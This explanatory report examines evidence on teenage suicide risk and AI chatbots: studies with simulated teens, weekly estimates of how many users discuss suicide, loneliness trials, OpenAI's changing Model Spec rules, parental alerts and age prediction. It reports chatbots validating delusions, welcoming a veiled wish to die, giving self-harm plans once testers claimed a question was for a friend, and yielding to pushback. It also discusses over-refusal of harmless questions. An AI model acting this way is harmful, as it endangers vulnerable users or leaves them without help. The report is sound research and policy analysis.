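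404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reported that ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of the questions in the next group down, those classed as high-risk. The chatbots also did not readily answer some questions from people looking for help. The researchers did not pose as teenagers and asked each question separately, so the study measured whether a chatbot would answer, not whether it would detect that a child was in trouble.

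For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), testers and psychiatrists from the Brainstorm Lab tried GPT-5 in ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the company offered them. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, so Claude had no teen mode to test. All four handled explicit statements about suicide and self-harm much better than earlier versions had, usually by expressing concern and suggesting a helpline or a trusted adult.

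The chatbots did worse when the signs were indirect or scattered over several messages. One tester, posing as a teenager, described symptoms of psychosis to Gemini and then claimed to have made a tool that could see the future. Gemini congratulated the tester and asked what the tool showed. Claude was better than the other chatbots at connecting scattered signs, as it was in the later experiment by Peart and colleagues.

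Clark found a similar pattern. The chatbots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to die when she used a euphemism for it. They may not have understood what she meant. That was perhaps forgivable for a general assistant in 2025, but some of these products were advertised as therapists.

A year later, the 52% failure rate for indirect suicide risk in *SAFE-Teen* suggests that the problem is still large. The tests from the two years used different scenarios and standards, so they can't show how much chatbots have improved. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reported milder results for two chatbots that answered questions from invented teenagers about eating and weight. The chatbots often validated the teenagers' feelings while discouraging drastic action, but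 they did not ask for more information. Without asking, a chatbot may give safe advice to a teenager and never learn that the teenager is dangerously ill.

### Persistence and long conversations

For *Fake friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds with problems involving mental health, eating or drugs. They recorded conversations of up to two hours, based on 20 prepared prompts for each teenager. When ChatGPT refused to answer, the researchers said the question was for a presentation or a friend, and ChatGPT often then answered. Adam Raine's parents describe a similar weakness.

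The researchers then repeated the prompts on a larger scale and classed 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, according to Education Week (2025). For the teenager who was self-harming, 44% of replies were harmful. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (PBS, 2025) reports that Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed plan. OpenAI responded that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognised and handled sensitive situations.

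Many of the prompts asked directly for dangerous information. The 53% figure is therefore closer to the chance that ChatGPT would give a harmful reply to a child seeking such information, rather than the rate at which ordinary teenagers received harmful replies. The result still matters because a suicidal teenager may well seek that information, and curiosity could lead other children to ask some of the same questions.

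*SAFE-Teen* measured the effect of persistence more carefully. The researchers copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Without the teen prompt, pushing back raised failures by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. The copies were identical until the teenager's reply, so pushing back probably caused these increases. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it.

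Tests with simulated teenagers provide less evidence about very long conversations. Common Sense Media's testers said that performance "degraded dramatically" as conversations grew longer. In one of their examples, Meta AI recognised possible signs of an eating disorder but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. *SAFE-Teen* stopped after 20 exchanges, and no simulated teenager in these tests came close to the amount of use that Raine's parents describe.

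### How far to trust the results

In all these tests, adults or AI models wrote the teenagers' messages. Clinicians found GPT-5.6 Terra's messages in *SAFE-Teen* mostly or very realistic, but no adolescents checked them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots about suicide. Real teenagers might drop more hints than the simulated ones, or stop replying as soon as a chatbot mentioned a helpline.

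The standard for a good reply is also uncertain. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist gave priority to safety, another to keeping the person engaged and a third to cultural context. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that worked on Common Sense Media's ratings, was one of the researchers.

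*SAFE-Teen* had a related difficulty with its AI grader. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of its conversations, and the grader matched the majority's view 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. In the 58 cases where both the grader and the majority rated the reply, their agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another across all the decisions was 0.55. An AI grader might also favour models from its own company. Anthropic's models did well, but so did OpenAI's and one version of Meta's.

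This disagreement makes a figure such as 43.3% fairly uncertain, because another group of clinicians might have arrived at 30% or 55%. The disagreement matters less when the same people graded every chatbot being compared, as in Brewster and colleagues' blinded study. Few psychiatrists, whatever their approach, would defend a chatbot that welcomed a child's veiled wish to die. In Clark's study, however, one person chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies, so it is better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they do.

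Nearly all the tests also assess only what the chatbot wrote, so a referral counts as a success even if the teenager ignores it. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported using a crisis line after the chatbot recommended one.

### What such cheap tests suggest about foreseeability

The early tests needed few resources. Clark's conversations took at most about 15 hours in total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found harmful replies with three accounts. According to its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), ChatGPT gave a simulated 13-year-old girl advice about self-harm within two minutes. A company with safety staff, clinical advisers and access to the model could have run the same tests before release for a tiny fraction of what it spent on training.

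A harm isn't foreseeable just because testing for it is inexpensive. These researchers published their results after Setzer and Raine had died, and they already knew from Garcia's lawsuit which harms to test for. Brewster and colleagues cite the lawsuit in their opening paragraph. A developer in 2023 had many more possible harms to consider, and a test that seems obvious after a death may not have seemed obvious before it. The researchers also tested later versions of the products, so their results don't prove what the same tests would have found when Setzer was using Character.AI.

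The hindsight argument is weaker in Raine's case, because OpenAI had recognised the basic danger before it launched GPT-4o. That model was still ChatGPT's default when the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its findings, less than four months after Raine died. Running the same test a few months earlier could well have shown that ChatGPT stopped refusing when a user offered an excuse.

All the 2025 tests were public by March 2026, when Mathias Habib's family alleges he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Four months earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had urged companies to fix safeguards that weakened in long conversations and to stop chatbots from discussing mental health with teenagers until the chatbots were safer. The course of Habib's conversations would have been harder to foresee, because none of the published tests simulated a teenager discussing Stoic philosophy for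 three months.

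## How much harm can be traced to chatbots

Tests with simulated teenagers measure what chatbots write, but no real teenager reads the replies. To trace harm across the population, researchers need to know how many real users are suicidal and whether those users would be better off without a chatbot.

### How many users talk about suicide

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, as ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Researchers were still using the estimate in November 2026, for example in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other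 mental health concerns who turn to chatbots for support.

OpenAI warned that the figure might change significantly, because a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations also flags some harmless ones. For example, if one user in 1,000 has such a conversation in a week, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of users, and four in ten of those flags will be mistakes. The estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out people who only hint at what they are planning.

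OpenAI gave no separate figure for teenagers, and theirs may well be higher. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high-school students said they had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt.

The company also estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that chatbot use is growing faster than replies are improving, so the total number of bad replies is still rising. The number of these conversations would have to almost triple to cancel out a 65% cut. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million to 800 million between April and October 2025, so the number of bad replies from ChatGPT may have fallen over those months, even if the total across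 all chatbots rose.

### Why a death after chatbot use proves little by itself

About 730,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's 800 million users made up about a tenth of the world's population. If they died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 1,400 of them would die each week even if chatbots had no effect. Among American teenagers, 64% use chatbots, so most of those who die by suicide would be chatbot users by coincidence alone. Journalists could therefore report a new case every day even if chatbots had caused none of the deaths.

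By the same arithmetic, national suicide statistics could look normal even if chatbots were causing many deaths. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%, it would cause 70 extra deaths a week, or more than 3,600 a year, but the worldwide total would rise by only half a per cent. Other causes produce much larger changes. The American suicide rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and has stayed near its record high since.

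A transcript can provide evidence of a chatbot's influence that coincidence does not explain. For example, if Adam Raine dropped his plan to alert someone at home after ChatGPT allegedly asked him to, the chatbot probably influenced at least that decision. A transcript that shows only deepening despair is equally consistent with an illness that was getting worse anyway.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm. In almost half of them, the chatbot had reportedly validated a delusion. Reports like these don't give a rate of harm, however many are collected, because nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

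To estimate a rate, researchers would have to follow a large group of teenagers. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) outlines a study of whether sustained chatbot use leads to new cases of depression at ages 13 to 17. The study would start with teenagers who were not depressed, measure their chatbot use and mood repeatedly, and check whether heavy users developed depression more often than otherwise similar light users. If the risk rose steadily with use, the evidence that chatbots cause depression would be stronger, but not conclusive, because distress could also lead teenagers to use chatbots more.

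Trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, so the groups start out equally distressed on average. But suicide is too rare for any practical trial to measure. One of the largest trials of whether chatbots relieve loneliness had about 12,000 participants and lasted four weeks. At the worldwide suicide rate, the chance of even one suicide in a group that size over four weeks is less than one in ten. Researchers therefore measure loneliness, mood and social contact, which are related to suicide risk but not the same as it.

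### Trials in adults

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first long trials, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot in one of nine ways for four weeks. Participants typed, or talked to either a neutral or an engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The researchers detected no effect of these differences on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

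In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants typically used a chatbot for about five minutes a day, and those who chose to use it more had worse results. However, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the loneliest people may have talked the most. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

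In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the first group compared with the second, and life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that participants found the conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Some of the effect might come from dwelling on personal problems every day, which the comparison group was not asked to do.

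Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the reverse and paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average participant to about the 46th percentile. Participants also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, but emotional state and broader well-being did not measurably change.

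Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they went without it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot might therefore make people slightly lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else, even if it never acts as a companion.

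Smaller trials found no harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But a trial of this size would probably fail, more than four times out of five, to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

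UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 new university students. A supportive chatbot was no better at easing loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely.

The most favourable results come from much shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. People also felt better when an experiment repeated the conversations daily for a week. These findings are compatible with the French trial if a conversation brings relief for an evening but, over a month, chatbot use replaces some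 time with friends.

### Studies that follow users for longer

Year-long studies can detect slower changes, but they usually let people choose how much they use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did reported lower well-being, mostly linked to spending less time with other people. The indirect associations were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Almost two-thirds of the original participants dropped out, and they may have included those most harmed or most helped.

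*How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

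*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found no link between AI use and whether people reported a mental health condition a year later. But only 25 participants newly reported one, and those who stayed in the study were at low risk to begin with.

None of these studies concerned teenagers, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings from adults may not apply to them. The review by Nagata and colleagues found mostly surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't establish whether distress or chatbot use came first. In one exception, Chinese researchers followed adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. The reviewers concluded that current evidence does not show that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

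In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported this more often. The figures are alarming but uncertain, because teenagers may disagree about what counts as encouragement, and even a few joking or careless answers can greatly inflate the apparent rate of a rare experience. The researchers would need to read the conversations to find out what the chatbots wrote.

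Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk, willingness to seek help or use of treatment.

### Evidence of benefit

Young people who ask chatbots about their mental health mostly like the answers. *By the Numbers* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which about a fifth had asked for such advice and 91.7% of those rated it somewhat or very helpful. These ratings are a weak measure of benefit, since the French participants also enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier, and participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to a chatbot that distorted their judgement. But some of the advice was probably good, and many of these young people may have had nowhere else to get it. About four in ten American teenagers with a recent major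 depressive episode report receiving no mental health care.

Zuromski and colleagues acknowledge that some users credit companion chatbots with preventing a suicide attempt. These users' accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of families suing over a death, but the two are biased in opposite directions. A survey of users can include people who believe a chatbot saved their life but not people who died after talking to one, while the lawsuits start from such deaths.

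The evidence is better for chatbots built specifically for therapy. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* cites a randomised trial in which people benefited from a language-model chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental health symptoms. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, also finds short-term improvements in symptoms, though the results vary. A company that sells a general assistant or a role-play service can't claim these results for its own product.

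### Existing distress and harm to a minority

Defenders of chatbots can argue that they mainly attract people who are already in distress. The Chinese study supports this, and it could account for much of the association in surveys. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 American adults and found that daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but depressed people may use AI more. Existing distress does not explain the result of the French trial, which randomly chose who would talk to a chatbot. Distress is probably the main reason that suicidal people are common among chatbot users, but personal conversations with chatbots may still make adults a little lonelier on average.

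Alternatively, chatbots may have little effect on most people but seriously harm a few. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This is only an association, but it involves the people one would worry about most.

An average can hide such a pattern. Suppose 98% of users gain 0.1 standard deviations of well-being and 2% lose two standard deviations. The average rises by about 0.06, and a trial of 981 people would include only about 20 of the badly harmed users. If the organisers excluded suicidal people for their own safety, the trial might include none. Even a small minority can be many people. If 1% of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate received a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

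Chatbots may also prevent more suicides than they cause. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and a sympathetic reply must sometimes help one of them get through the night. No study has counted the deaths caused or prevented, so neither the companies nor their critics can say which number is larger.

### Why an average benefit does not excuse a preventable failure

Suppose a chatbot prevents 100 suicides in a year and causes 20, so 80 fewer people die than would have without it. Suppose also that an affordable safeguard would have prevented 15 of those 20 deaths without making the chatbot less useful to everyone else. The 100 lives the chatbot saved do not make it reasonable for the company to leave out the safeguard, just as saving thousands of patients does not excuse a hospital from counting the instruments before a surgeon closes a wound.

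The benefits do matter when a safeguard would reduce them. A safeguard that saved 15 people would still lead to more deaths overall if it made the chatbot so guarded that it prevented 70 suicides instead of 100. This is a realistic concern. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, possibly because the chatbots had become too cautious. Other chatbots refused to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is, and some adults in a crisis were distressed when a chatbot referred them elsewhere.

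A company could therefore defend leaving out a safeguard by showing that the safeguard would have done more harm than good. That defense might well work for a safeguard that ends every conversation mentioning suicide. It would be much harder to make for one that stops ChatGPT from advising a 16-year-old to hide an injury from his mother, because it is hard to see who would lose anything.

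## Crisis responses, alerts to parents and age checks

Companies try to protect suicidal teenagers mainly through the chatbot's replies, alerts to parents or emergency services, and checks on users' ages. The age checks affect the other two measures, because a company can apply its rules for teenagers, or alert a parent, only if it realises that the user is a teenager.

### OpenAI's rules on suicide since 2022

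OpenAI publishes rules for ChatGPT's conversations about suicide, and has changed them several times. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes guidelines from July 2022 in which OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse such conversations with a reply such as "I can't answer that".

OpenAI took a different approach in its May 2024 *Model Spec*. It told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. The model "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage or enable self-harm. In the sample replies, the model refuses to answer a user who asks about suicide methods and begins to point them towards help. If a user says they may kill themselves, it sympathises, suggests talking to someone they trust and gives emergency contacts. OpenAI marked as wrong a reply that expressed discomfort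 and moved on to another subject. The instruction to stay in the conversation was therefore aimed at chatbots that drop the subject, and it did not require the model to answer dangerous questions.

In their press release, *News Alert* (2025), the lawyers for Adam Raine's parents call staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one. The document they describe ranks the ban higher, as a rule that developers and users cannot override. Its guidance on staying engaged is a default, which they can override.

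Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the two instructions contradict each other. But they can be compatible, since a helpline volunteer can stay on the line and still withhold dangerous information. OpenAI's samples each cover a single message about suicide. None covers a user who turns down help for the fifth time or comes back every night for a month, when the two instructions are hardest to follow together.

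OpenAI revised the rules again in February 2025, two months before Raine died. His parents complain that it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. The new list does omit them, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm in the same words, under a heading about risky situations. The press release therefore overstates the change when it describes the ban as downgraded to taking care and preventing imminent harm. The February version also told the model to avoid normalising harmful behaviour, and said it "should never" change or quit the conversation, where the earlier version had said "should not".

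If the complaint describes Raine's last weeks accurately, ChatGPT's responses violated OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI could still have been negligent, because a company can write a sound rule and be careless about training the model to follow it or checking that it does. The training and test records therefore matter more than the wording of the rules. The family can also argue that the 2022 rule was safer, since a chatbot that always declines to discuss suicide cannot become a teenager's confidant about it.

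The lawyers also point to the timing, counting self-harm language in 1.6% of Raine's messages in January 2025, 11% in March and 17% in April. However, publishing a rule does not change a model. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it intended its researchers and data labellers to use the Model Spec to create training data. It had not yet used that version, although it had already trained models on some of the material behind it. ChatGPT's behaviour could therefore have changed before or after either publication date, and only OpenAI's training records can show when.

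In its October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also applies the rule to users who do not say outright that they are suicidal. It calls for the same supportive response when the context strongly suggests a danger to the user's life, such as a remark that everyone might be better off if the user went away. The rule now also forbids encouraging delusions or mania.

In December, OpenAI published separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships. OpenAI also promises extra care when a teenager asks the chatbot to keep unsafe behaviour secret. This promise bears directly on the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT advised their son to hide an injury.

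OpenAI has also partly returned to refusal for teenagers. It said in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even for creative writing. This would block the excuse Raine used, but it could also turn away a 16-year-old who wants to write a poem about a friend's death.

The latest version, from October 2026, mostly reorganises the guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups it around five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person intends. If the model follows this guidance, it could help with distress that a user reveals gradually.

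Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The suicide examples from 2024 had much the same weakness.

### Whether a chatbot should refuse or stay

Both sides of this dispute agree that a chatbot should not give a suicidal teenager dangerous information, but they disagree about whether it should keep talking about suicide at all.

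Refusals are easier to test than sympathetic replies, because a tester can see at once whether a model declined, while even psychiatrists disagree about whether a sympathetic reply was a good one. A firm refusal also prevents the long, intimate conversations about suicide in which safeguards weaken. Some clinicians lean toward refusal for teenagers, as Common Sense Media did in its 2025 advice to companies.

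The argument against refusal is that it can leave someone in danger without help. A teenager who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and is told "I can't answer that" may conclude that nobody wants to hear about them. Many young people who turn to AI for mental health support have nobody else to confide in.

Anthropic designs Claude to stay supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people. Anthropic says this is consistent with evidence-based crisis intervention, which aims to reduce isolation, help people manage their emotions and make sure they feel heard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* likewise describes ChatGPT as a place where people can work through their feelings and get guidance towards friends, family or professionals.

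Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer rules that keep people talking, but they are not the only ones to make this argument. The review by Crisis Text Line staff described adults in crisis who were distressed when a chatbot referred them elsewhere.

The comparison with crisis work is weakest on duration. A helpline counsellor tries to get someone through a bad night and then hand them over to other people, whereas Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. Crisis work gives a good reason for a chatbot to stay in the conversation until the immediate danger has passed, but not for it to be the only one the user tells. Clinicians weigh these risks differently, as the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did.

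OpenAI uses a compromise it calls safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and responds cautiously to the rest. With a suicidal teenager, the model might withhold the unsafe information, ask whether they are safe now and who else is at home, and keep asking whom they could tell. It would have to persist for this to work, but Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots stopped recommending outside help sooner than older ones.

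OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes another approach, a router that sends parts of conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. This may help, but more reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. In OpenAI's mental health test, GPT-5.1 Thinking did much worse than its faster counterpart.

In October 2025 OpenAI said that, by its own measure, its work with mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. But a year later, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's new mode for teenagers missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals its testers thought were warranted. ChatGPT also scored below the 95% the testers required on three of the five harms they treated as most severe.

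These figures cover only what the chatbot wrote, and there is still almost no evidence about what happened to the users. The choice between refusal and support therefore rests largely on evidence about how people respond to human counsellors, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to chatbots.

### Parental controls and the route to an alert

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's. According to Common Sense Media, the parent can set quiet hours, manage some settings and be notified in a limited range of high-risk situations. Quiet hours could matter, since the *First Amended Complaint* places Raine's last exchange with ChatGPT at about 4:30 a.m., but he could have avoided the restriction by opening another account.

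Some of the newer controls are easy to defeat. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, instructions and classifiers that OpenAI applies to accounts it believes belong to teenagers. Parents can schedule Study Hours, when new chats open in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. Common Sense Media's testers bypassed this mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from their message. This matters little for homework, but a teenager determined to avoid a parent's attention will look for similar gaps in more important controls.

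An alert helps only if the company knows that the user is a teenager, a parent has linked an account, a classifier detects the danger, and the parent notices the message and responds well. If the classifier correctly identified 13,500 teenagers in danger but only one family in four had linked accounts, about 3,400 of those teenagers would have a parent who received a warning. Many parents do not know that their teenager uses chatbots, so they will not link accounts.

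### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suicidal crises are rare in any one week, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million teenage users, of whom 0.15%, or 15,000, are in serious danger. (The share comes from OpenAI's weekly estimate for all its users.) Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

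- Correct alerts: 15,000 × 0.90 = 13,500
- False alarms: 9,985,000 × 0.01 = 99,850
- Share of alerts that are correct: 13,500 / 113,350 ≈ 12%

About seven in eight alerts would be wrong, and 1,500 teenagers in danger would go undetected. The alerts would still be useful, because a flagged teenager would be about 80 times as likely to be in danger as the average user, and many parents would want to know about a one-in-eight chance that their child was suicidal.

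False alarms also add up. If each week's errors were independent, a teenager who was never in danger would have a 41% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99^52). In practice, the same teenagers would probably set them off repeatedly, such as those who write gloomy song lyrics, so fewer families would receive one. Those that did might soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

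The table compares the basic detector with three ways a company can reduce false alarms, using invented but plausible figures. One is to use a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Another is to send an alert only after flags in two separate weeks. The figures for this option assume that the danger lasts that long and that the errors are independent. In the third, staff read every flagged conversation and pass on 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones.

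| System | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct | Teenagers in danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 13,500 | 99,850 | 12% | 1,500 |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 13,500 | 9,985 | 57% | 1,500 |
| Flags in two separate weeks | 12,150 | about 1,000 | 92% | 2,850 |
| Staff review | 10,800 | about 5,000 | 68% | 4,200 |

Waiting for a second flag looks most accurate, but it delays every alert and doesn't help a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night of a crisis. ChatGPT may work in a similar way. Common Sense Media's testers received no alerts on new accounts, but did receive them on accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. They concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

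A system like that would probably have identified Raine as at risk, because his flagged messages increased over several months. But a parent who links an account because they are already worried would reasonably expect it to work that night. The company could lower the threshold for the most explicit statements, which are less likely to be false alarms, and wait for further signs only when the evidence is weaker.

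Staff review is slower and more expensive. Reviewing 113,350 flagged conversations a week at ten minutes each would take nearly 19,000 hours, the work of about 470 full-time employees. A service with 10 million teenage users could probably afford that, and the two school apps that Common Sense Media tested already employ people to call guardians. Reviewers would also miss some real cases, as assumed in the table, and would read teenagers' most private messages.

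### Privacy, unsafe homes and the cost of silence

Teenagers who know that a chatbot may alert their parents may tell it less. If a third of the 15,000 in danger stopped mentioning suicide, the basic detector would produce 9,000 correct alerts instead of 13,500. The chatbot would also have no chance to encourage the other 5,000 to get help. The figure of a third is invented, and the real effect might be much smaller, but a company should measure it before assuming that more alerts make teenagers safer.

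Some teenagers are in danger from their parents. A violent father could learn from an alert that his daughter has been talking about him, or hostile parents could learn that their son is gay. A company can limit the damage by telling parents only that their child may need support. It could also let the teenager choose a trusted contact in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. The company might require this contact to be an adult, because some teenagers would choose a friend their own age who wouldn't know what to do. Staff who review an alert could also look for signs of abuse and, if they find any, send the alert to the trusted contact instead of the parent.

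OpenAI says it will try to contact the parents of an under-18 user who has suicidal thoughts, and will contact the authorities only if it cannot reach the parents and harm is imminent. The chatbot itself is not supposed to announce this on its own initiative. In one example from OpenAI's February 2025 rules, a user is frightened of a stranger outside their home, and a reply claiming to contact the police is classed as overstepping. Any call would have to come from staff or a separate system. That seems sensible, since a police visit can frighten or humiliate a teenager who was never in danger, and the company may not know where the user is.

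Failing to alert anyone can also cause harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*, court filings show that ChatGPT never ended a session with Raine or alerted anyone. If the hundreds of flags on his messages were generated while he was alive, concern about false alarms hardly applies to his case, because repeated warnings over months are much stronger evidence than a single flag. His mother lived in the same house and, by the family's account, did not know what he was writing.

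The lawyers' press release also cites an interview in which Sam Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. Applying the worldwide suicide rate to ChatGPT's audience gives a similar number, so Altman probably calculated his estimate that way. If it is even roughly right, OpenAI's systems hold warnings about many people shortly before they die.

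Nobody has shown that alerts from chatbots prevent suicides. A company could begin to find out by reporting how many alerts it sends, how often recipients consider them justified, and how long they take to arrive.

### Finding out a user's age

The simplest age check is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth. It costs almost nothing and collects little information, but a 12-year-old can get past it in seconds. Children who give their real age still receive whatever protection the company offers.

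Age prediction estimates a user's age from their behaviour. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI's system uses the age of the account, the times when the person is active, patterns of use, topics of conversation and stated age. A user who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon and is inactive during school hours is probably a teenager, although a maths teacher might show a similar pattern. In December 2025 OpenAI said that it was starting to introduce the system and would apply the teenage version of ChatGPT whenever it was unsure of a user's age. Adults given that version by mistake would be able to prove their age.

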